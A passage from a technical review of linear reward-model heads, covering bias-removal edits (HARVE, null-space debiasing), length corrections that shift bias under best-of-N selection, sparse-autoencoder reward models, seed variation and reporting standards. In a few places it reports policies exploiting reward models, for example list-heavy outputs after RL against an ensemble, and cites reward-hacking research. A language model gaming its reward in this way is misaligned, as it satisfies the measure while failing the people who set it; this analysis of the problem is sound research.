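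Fine-tuning may have been a weak baseline. It used at most 942 pairs and kept the head frozen, while HARVE changes only the head. Retraining just the head on the same 157 pairs would have been a closer comparison.

Accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench also rose for seven of the eight models. RM-Mistral gained the most, rising from 44% to 65%. For GRM-Llama-3.2, accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics. These results aren't a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench into account when choosing α. They also report only the hard pairs, and in Hong and colleagues' experiments a gain on hard pairs came with a nearly equal loss on easy ones.

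Liu and colleagues further argue that the fooled pairs isolate the direction that the model rewards, because the average cosine between w and the flaw direction is −0.05 with all training pairs and +0.24 with only the fooled ones. But the selection guarantees a positive cosine. In every fooled pair, w·(h_flawed − h_sound) is above zero by definition, so its average over these pairs must be too. Selecting the pairs that fool a random head would have the same effect. Some of the directions come from only three fooled pairs, so they may largely reflect the content of those texts. The accuracy on held-out pairs is much better evidence that the method works.

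The chosen values of α change what the edit does. For any direction v in the edited space, the new head satisfies

w_new·v = (1 − α)(w·v).

With α = 1, the head ignores the flaw directions. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50, so all eight edited heads penalise directions that the original heads rewarded. At 2.50, the penalty is 1.5 times the original reward. This correction, fitted to labelled examples, may well be useful, but it does more than remove the head's sensitivity to these directions.

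They also split each flaw direction into a part shared with writing style and a remainder. Removing the style part alone lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainder alone raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the features interact, but a linear head has no interactions. For a single flaw direction v, removing each of its two perpendicular parts changes the reward for v by amounts that add up exactly to the change from removing v. Accuracy can still jump because it changes only when a reward gap crosses zero, and removing both parts may push a gap across zero when removing either one would not.

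### An edit that doesn't depend on the coordinates

HARVE uses ordinary projection, so the same edit can preserve most of a reward model's preferences or reverse most of them, depending on how the network stores its activations. With the earlier head (0.3, 1), direction v = (1, 1) and S = diag(100, 1), ordinary projection with α = 1 gives the head (−0.35, 0.35). Its reward no longer changes along v, but its reward gaps have a correlation of −0.91 with those of the original head, so most of the original preferences are reversed. If the network stores the first coordinate ten times smaller, the head becomes (3, 1) and the direction becomes (0.1, 1). Projecting and converting back to the original coordinates then gives (0.29, −0.29). This reward also doesn't change along v, but its gaps have a correlation of +0.91 with the original ones.

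To avoid this, we can look for the head w′ that ignores v and changes the reward gaps on the reference pairs as little as possible. That means minimising the average squared change, (w′ − w)ᵀS(w′ − w), subject to w′·v = 0. At the minimum, S(w′ − w) must be a multiple of v, so the change in w points along S⁻¹v. The condition w′·v = 0 fixes its size:

w′ = w − S⁻¹v (w·v) / (vᵀS⁻¹v)

For several directions, placed side by side as the columns of a matrix V, the formula becomes

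w′ = w − S⁻¹V(VᵀS⁻¹V)⁻¹Vᵀw.

In the example, this formula gives (0.29, −0.29) whichever way the network stores its coordinates. The root mean square change in the reward gaps is 1.3, compared with 6.5 for ordinary projection in the original coordinates. Since S⁻¹v is the best linear estimator of the concept, the edit subtracts a multiple of the estimated concept from the reward. Belrose and colleagues derived an equivalent formula in 2023 for LEACE, a method that erases a concept from hidden vectors. If S is a multiple of the identity matrix, the edit reduces to ordinary projection.

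The main difficulty is estimating S⁻¹. Along directions in which the reference pairs barely differ, a large change in w barely affects the reward differences between them, so the formula may put very large weights on those directions. New responses that do differ along them would then get extreme rewards. Shrinking S towards the identity matrix prevents this but makes the result depend on the coordinates again. Shrinking S towards the covariance matrix of all hidden vectors is better because that matrix changes with the coordinates in the same way as S.

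### Which biases a linear edit can fix

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use ordinary projection to remove known biases from five reward models. Their method, null-space debiasing, takes a bias direction p of length 1 and subtracts its component from every hidden vector before the head. For a linear head this is the same as editing the weights:

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

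The directions are differences of means from controlled examples. For length, the researchers took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite them at two to three times the length. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, in per cent:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
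|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The older DeBERTa model preferred long answers, and without that preference it did no better than chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often chose a wrong answer over a long correct one. The edit corrected most of this in three of them and made little difference to Skywork-Llama-8B.

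The method also reduced the bias against expressions of uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average before the edit, and by less than 2 points afterwards in every model. But the edit also weakened a useful preference for direct answers. Before the edit, whenever Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the answers to a mathematics question correctly, it scored the direct version above the hedged one. After the edit, it did so in only 60% of cases.

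Another test measured whether the models favour stated confidence when the answer is correct. After a full projection, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because the removed direction also carried information about correctness. The effect on position bias, a preference for answers at a certain place in a list, also varied by model. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four places fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

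Sycophancy was harder to fix. Even on questions that the reward models could answer correctly, they preferred the user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement with the user, which reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions. It also reduced helpful agreement, where the user is right and the model alone would have been wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%, because the edit removes the same reward for agreement whether the user is right or wrong.

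They also found that rewards depend slightly on whether a response resembles the writing of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, with some between 0.2 and 0.4. They argue that this bias has several sources and depends on the prompt, so a single direction can't capture it.

Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together hardly changed general accuracy, which fell from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. But for one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. If someone trained a language model with that edited head and left the KL penalty unchanged, the penalty would be much stronger relative to the reward.

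### Length corrections that fail under selection

A correction can also pass its own test and still fail when someone uses the reward model to choose between responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studied a length correction from Huang and colleagues (2025). The correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length over responses to many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the rewards. Across five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

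They then used the corrected rewards for best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several responses to one prompt, so only reward differences within a prompt matter. Within prompts, the correlation between reward and length was now negative in all four newer reward models, and in three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. On mathematics problems, the correlation was positive in all five models after the correction, and larger than before in the newer four. The accuracy of the selected mathematics answers fell by 3.6 points for one model.

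Prompt offsets can cause this kind of failure. Suppose two responses to a simple question have 100 and 200 words and both get a reward of 0, while two responses to a demanding question have 500 and 600 words and both get 4. Reward doesn't vary with length within either prompt, but across all four responses it rises by about 0.94 per hundred words. Subtracting this trend reduces the overall correlation to zero but introduces a bias against length, because the longer response to each question now scores about 0.94 lower than the shorter one.

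Null-space debiasing did better in a similar test, perhaps because its length direction came from pairs of answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose among 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. They estimated a new length direction for this test from similar prompts. Debiasing reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, and the chosen responses did better in a length-adjusted comparison for four of the five models.

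Suppressing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty on length. Without the penalty, the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, did not change during training. The strongest penalty cut responses from 204 to 170 tokens, but confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The researchers attribute this to reward models favouring confident responses and to the penalty discouraging the extra words that hedging requires.

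They also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't reliably tell a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response is known. The proof constructs four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test data but start training from different language models, and each case has a different outcome.

### Heads with sparse features

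Editing would be easier if each weight belonged to a recognisable feature. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, try to achieve this with a model called SARM. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection. SARM places one halfway through a Llama model and discards the later layers. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The reward is the sum of each feature's activation z_i times its weight w_i, and training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A language model then labels the features from the texts that activate them.

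A feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of 0.0008, while the weights shown for features about compliments, profanity and bypassing restrictions are between 0.00001 and 0.00006 in size. The larger weight doesn't show that programming affects the reward more, because a scale factor can move between a feature's activation and its weight, just as it can between h and w. SARM's autoencoder sets a unit by scaling each feature's direction to length 1, but some features' activations may still vary much more than others'. If one feature's activation typically differs by 0.5 between two responses, a weight of 0.0008 contributes 0.0004 to a typical reward gap. If another's typically differs by 20, a weight of 0.00005 contributes 0.001. To compare features, one should multiply each weight by the standard deviation of that feature's activation differences on the reference pairs,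 then divide by the standard deviation of the reward gaps.

SARM's weights also remain a filter. Its developers argue that one can adjust a single weight without affecting unrelated features, because the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. Changing w_i has no effect on a response that doesn't activate feature i. But features with perpendicular directions can be active in the same responses, and training may have given one of them a negative weight only to cancel part of another. Setting that weight to zero would then change how the model rewards the other feature's concept, just as deleting the second weight from the head (1, −1) would make it reward length.

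## Checking a comparison before reporting it

To test any claim about reward weights, one can change the model without changing its training loss or its rankings, then recompute the reported number. If the number changes, it depends partly on something other than the preferences in the data. HARVE's method of editing a head fails this test because its result depends on how the network stores its coordinates.

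### Five changes to try

A constant shift adds a number to the bias b. A prompt offset adds the same vector to the hidden vectors of all responses to a prompt, with a different vector for each prompt. Positive scaling multiplies w and b by the same positive number. Another change adds an unseen direction to w. A compensated change of coordinates replaces every hidden vector h with Ah and every head w with A⁻ᵀw, and requires recomputing S and the concept direction v from the new hidden vectors. Of these five changes, only scaling affects the training loss, and it keeps every ranking.

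| Number | Constant shift | Prompt offset | Positive scaling | Unseen direction added | Compensated change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | changes | same | changes | same | same |
| Length of w | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Single reward | changes | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Reward gap | same | same | changes | same on training pairs | same |
| Pair accuracy | same | same | same | same on training pairs | same |
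| Raw cosine of two heads | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | same | same | same | same if the reference pairs don't differ along it | same |
| w·v | same | same if v comes from pairs that share a prompt | changes | same if v comes from training pairs | same |

The raw cosine passes the first three columns, which probably makes it look safer than it is. Pair accuracy passes every column on the training pairs, but so would a constant, so passing the test doesn't make a number informative. InternLM2-reward and RM-Mistral, for example, had nearly the same overall accuracy but quite different weaknesses.

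Scaling changes the gaps between rewards, which affects claims about how many people prefer a response but not claims about which response ranks higher.

w·v has to meet the most conditions. If the agreeable texts used to compute v answer cooking questions and the disagreeable ones answer coding questions, v includes the difference between the prompts' offsets. If v is an average of training difference vectors, every unseen direction is at right angles to it, so adding one to w can't change w·v. That may not hold if v comes from texts written specially to show a concept. Scaling v to length 1 would also make the check in the last column fail. Even when w·v meets all these conditions, it doesn't measure causes earlier in the network, where attribution and patching gave different answers.

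Some of this checking is unnecessary because Skalse and colleagues prove that any transformation that leaves an object unchanged also leaves unchanged anything computed from it. The gap correlation uses only reward gaps, so prompt offsets and changes of coordinates can't affect it. For the same reason, no formula applied to choice probabilities within prompts can recover the prompt offsets.

Some published measures change when a prompt offset adds the same amount to every reward for a prompt. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's "linear reliance" on a feature as the feature's weight in the best linear approximation of the reward. Suppose length is the only feature, and two responses of 100 and 200 words to one prompt both get a reward of 0. The reliance on length is 0. Adding 10 to both rewards raises it to (1×10 + 2×10) / (1² + 2²) = 6 per hundred words, although the longer response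 still gets no more reward than the shorter one. They point out this weakness and give a centred version that prompt offsets don't change.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* compares the ten heads on a shared Gemma backbone. Offsets alone could explain why their rewards for single responses vary, so the paper also measures the variance of their reward gaps. This variance is substantial on all four sets of RewardBench pairs, which rules out offsets as the whole explanation, and the paper concludes that the heads learned different preferences. But gap variance fails the scaling column because it changes with a head's scale. If one head gives a pair a gap of 2 and another head, pointing in the same direction but twice as long, gives it 4, the gaps vary even though the heads rank everything the same way. Standardising each head's gaps first would settle whether the heads' preferences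 differ.

### A worked case

Suppose two heads on one frozen backbone have weights (7, 0.3, 1) and (0, 0.6, −2). Their dot product is −1.82 and their lengths are 7.08 and 2.09, so the raw cosine is −0.12. A reader would probably conclude that the heads are almost unrelated.

Suppose also that the training pairs never differ on the first coordinate, so the training loss doesn't depend on either model's first weight. Setting both weights to 0 gives a raw cosine of −0.83, and setting both to 7 gives +0.91, so the raw cosine fails the test.

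The covariance-weighted cosine needs reference pairs. Here are four difference vectors and the gaps that the heads assign:

| Difference vector | Gap from (7, 0.3, 1) | Gap from (0, 0.6, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 10, −1) | 2 | 8 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1.3 | −1.4 |
| (0, 1, −1) | −0.7 | 2.6 |

If the top two pairs are the reference pairs and each is counted in both orders, S is diag(0, 100, 1). The average product of the gaps is (16 + 16) / 2 = 16, and the average squared gaps are 10 and 40, so the correlation is 16 / √(10 × 40) = +0.80. With the bottom two pairs, S is diag(0, 1, 1) and the correlation is −1.82 / √(1.09 × 4.36) = −0.83.

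Both results are correct. The heads agree on the second coordinate and disagree on the third. In the top pairs, the responses differ mostly on the second coordinate, so the agreement dominates. In the bottom pairs, they differ equally on both coordinates, and the disagreement dominates because the weights on the third are larger.

If the gaps are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the heads choose the same response with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is about 80% in the first case and 19% in the second. The gaps for the four pairs in the table are far from Gaussian, and the heads agree on the top two pairs but not on either of the bottom two. Counting agreements directly takes no extra work, so it's better to report the count as well.

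Mixing different kinds of pairs can be worse than choosing one kind. If half the reference pairs come from a Gaussian set with the first S and half from a Gaussian set with the second S, the pooled S is diag(0, 50.5, 1) and the correlation is +0.64. The formula then gives 72% agreement, but the heads agree on about 49% of the pairs. This gap arises because pairs with large differences dominate the correlation, while all pairs count equally towards the agreement.

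Another choice of S shows why the table has a condition for unseen directions. Suppose the reference pairs differ by about 1 on the first coordinate, where the training pairs never differed. With S = diag(1, 100, 1), the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.33. The whole drop comes from the weight of 7, which the preference data didn't determine.

### Choosing and reporting the reference pairs

The reference pairs are therefore part of the result. A gap correlation of 0.80 means little until the reader knows which pairs produced it.

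The right pairs depend on the claim. Held-out pairs from a preference dataset naturally suit a claim about what two heads learned from that dataset. For a claim about what a language model would learn from each head, it makes more sense to sample several responses per prompt from that language model, since those are the responses training will score. Either way, the two responses in a pair should answer the same prompt.

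A language model's responses also change during training, so one set of samples may not be enough. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a bias correction on the responses produced by best-of-N selection or training, starting from at least two language models. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a bias was gone and hadn't moved to another feature. Two heads can be compared the same way, by computing the gap correlation on ordinary samples and again on the responses that either head selects.

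Researchers should choose the pairs before they see any correlations, because in the worked case someone who chose them afterwards could report either a positive or a negative correlation. They should state where the prompts came from, which models generated the responses and with what sampling settings, and how many prompts and pairs they used. They should also report the correlation separately for each category of prompt, because pooling the categories can hide a reversal in sign.

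To estimate the chance level, it is better to train heads on the same pairs with the labels randomly swapped than to use random weight vectors. These heads go through the same training procedure as the real ones but have no preferences to learn. Correlating the gaps of random weight vectors is easy, but the vectors are drawn at random in the stored coordinates, so this baseline fails the last column of the table.

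### Retraining with new seeds

The five changes are algebraic, and retraining with a new random seed is the corresponding experiment. The seed sets the head's initial weights and usually the order of the training data. If two runs differ only in the seed, the data and the training procedure did not determine whatever changes between them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Helping or Herding?*, using models that are small by current standards. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and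 helpful dialogue.

On held-out preference pairs, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. For the largest size it was 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The models agreed much less when they had to pick the best of several new summaries written by a language model:

| Candidates | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining | Chance |
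|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that reward models agree on familiar data and diverge elsewhere, but the models' accuracies alone don't establish that they agree on familiar data. Two models that are each right on 71% of pairs could agree on anywhere from 42% to 100% of them, so some of the disagreement found elsewhere may already have been present on the held-out pairs. Agreement on the top choice also falls as the number of candidates grows, even if the responses are no less familiar.

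Their reinforcement learning runs are better evidence of divergence. As training changed the language model's summaries, the reward models' rankings of those summaries became less correlated. The correlation fell more when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models with different pretraining also agreed less than those with the same pretraining.

More recently, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Across five seeds, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was only 1.1 points for the average score, but 3.6 for safety and 7.2 for Ties, a category that tests how a model scores answers of similar quality. The paper also ran one seed five times to measure the noise from hardware and software. This gave standard deviations of 0.4 points for the average and 0.8 for Ties, so nearly all the variation in Ties came from the seed. The category scores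 for these repeated runs don't average to the stated overall score, so the smaller figures deserve some caution.

These figures don't compare the heads themselves, but for heads on a frozen backbone, measuring the gap correlation between seeds directly takes little compute. The ten Gemma heads are an example, with only 2,048 weights each. The researchers first trained one model with one head until its loss reached 0.3, then froze the backbone, attached nine more heads and trained all ten on the summed loss. Since all ten heads used the same pass through the network, they presumably saw the same pairs in the same order. If so, the differences among the nine new heads came from their initial weights, and longer training would shrink these differences along every direction that the training pairs cover. The researchers call the ten models independently trained, which overstates how much could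 vary between them.

The correlation between seeds also gives a standard for other comparisons. Suppose five heads trained on one dataset have an average gap correlation of 0.75 with each other, as do five heads trained on another, and the correlation between heads from different datasets averages 0.60. The datasets have led to different preferences, but seed noise makes the difference look much larger than it is. If each head's gaps are the sum of a part common to its dataset and independent seed noise, the correlation between the common parts is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

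### What agreement between seeds can't show

Comparing seeds reveals only what varies between runs. If every run started its head at zero and used plain gradient descent, the unseen part of w would be zero every time, so the runs would agree on it even though the data hadn't determined it. A shared backbone has a similar effect. Christian and colleagues found lasting differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, which new seeds on one of those backbones might never have revealed. But they used fixed seeds, so their experiments don't show how large these differences are compared with seed variation.

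Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, have the same limit. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, choosing the best of 64 summaries with a single three-billion-parameter reward model beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. But all the models in an ensemble could share an error. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's responses were lists.

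*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small trainable additions inside the backbone, resisted this kind of exploitation better than several linear heads on a shared backbone. That makes sense, because a head can't use a feature that the backbone doesn't represent.

The rule for combining scores should also pass the test. Prompt offsets can change which response has the highest median or minimum score, so Eisenstein and colleagues added their centring penalty before using these rules. Offsets don't change which response has the highest mean, because each model's offset shifts the mean equally for every response to the prompt. But multiplying one model's rewards by 10 lets that model dominate the mean, so the models need a common scale before averaging.

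### Intervals

An uncertainty interval should be for the quantity in the claim, so a claim about which of two responses is better needs an interval for the gap between their rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a family of reward models that predict a reward r and an uncertainty u for each response and report the range r ± βu, where β sets the width. Uncertainty about an offset shared by all responses to a prompt can widen both ranges without affecting the gap, so overlapping ranges don't show that the order of the two responses is in doubt.

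The uncertainty of a comparison also depends on which observations are independent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compares two ways of choosing training prompts for a language model, using three seeds and 120 evaluation prompts. The paper treats the prompts as repeated measurements of each trained model, so the sample size is three. The differences between the two methods for the three seeds were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All are positive, but a standard 95% interval for their mean runs from −0.023 to 0.069, which includes zero.

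Ten thousand reference pairs can give a very precise correlation between two heads, but they can't show what another training run would have produced. To support a claim about two datasets or training methods, one should resample both the prompts and the seeds. Five heads on each side give 25 correlations between the groups, but these come from only ten training runs.

### What to report

- The layer and token that supply h, and whether h comes before or after the final normalisation step.
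- The centring: any penalty or convention that set the offsets in training, and whether the correlation subtracts the mean gap or counts each pair in both orders.
- The unit of any gap or product, such as log-odds, rating points or standard deviations of the gaps on the reference pairs.
- The reference pairs, with their source, their number, the models that wrote the responses and the results for each category.
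- The estimator of S, including any shrinkage, or a statement that the correlation came directly from the two lists of gaps.
- The number of seeds, what each seed changed, the correlation between seeds, and an interval that states whether it covers new prompts, new training runs or both.
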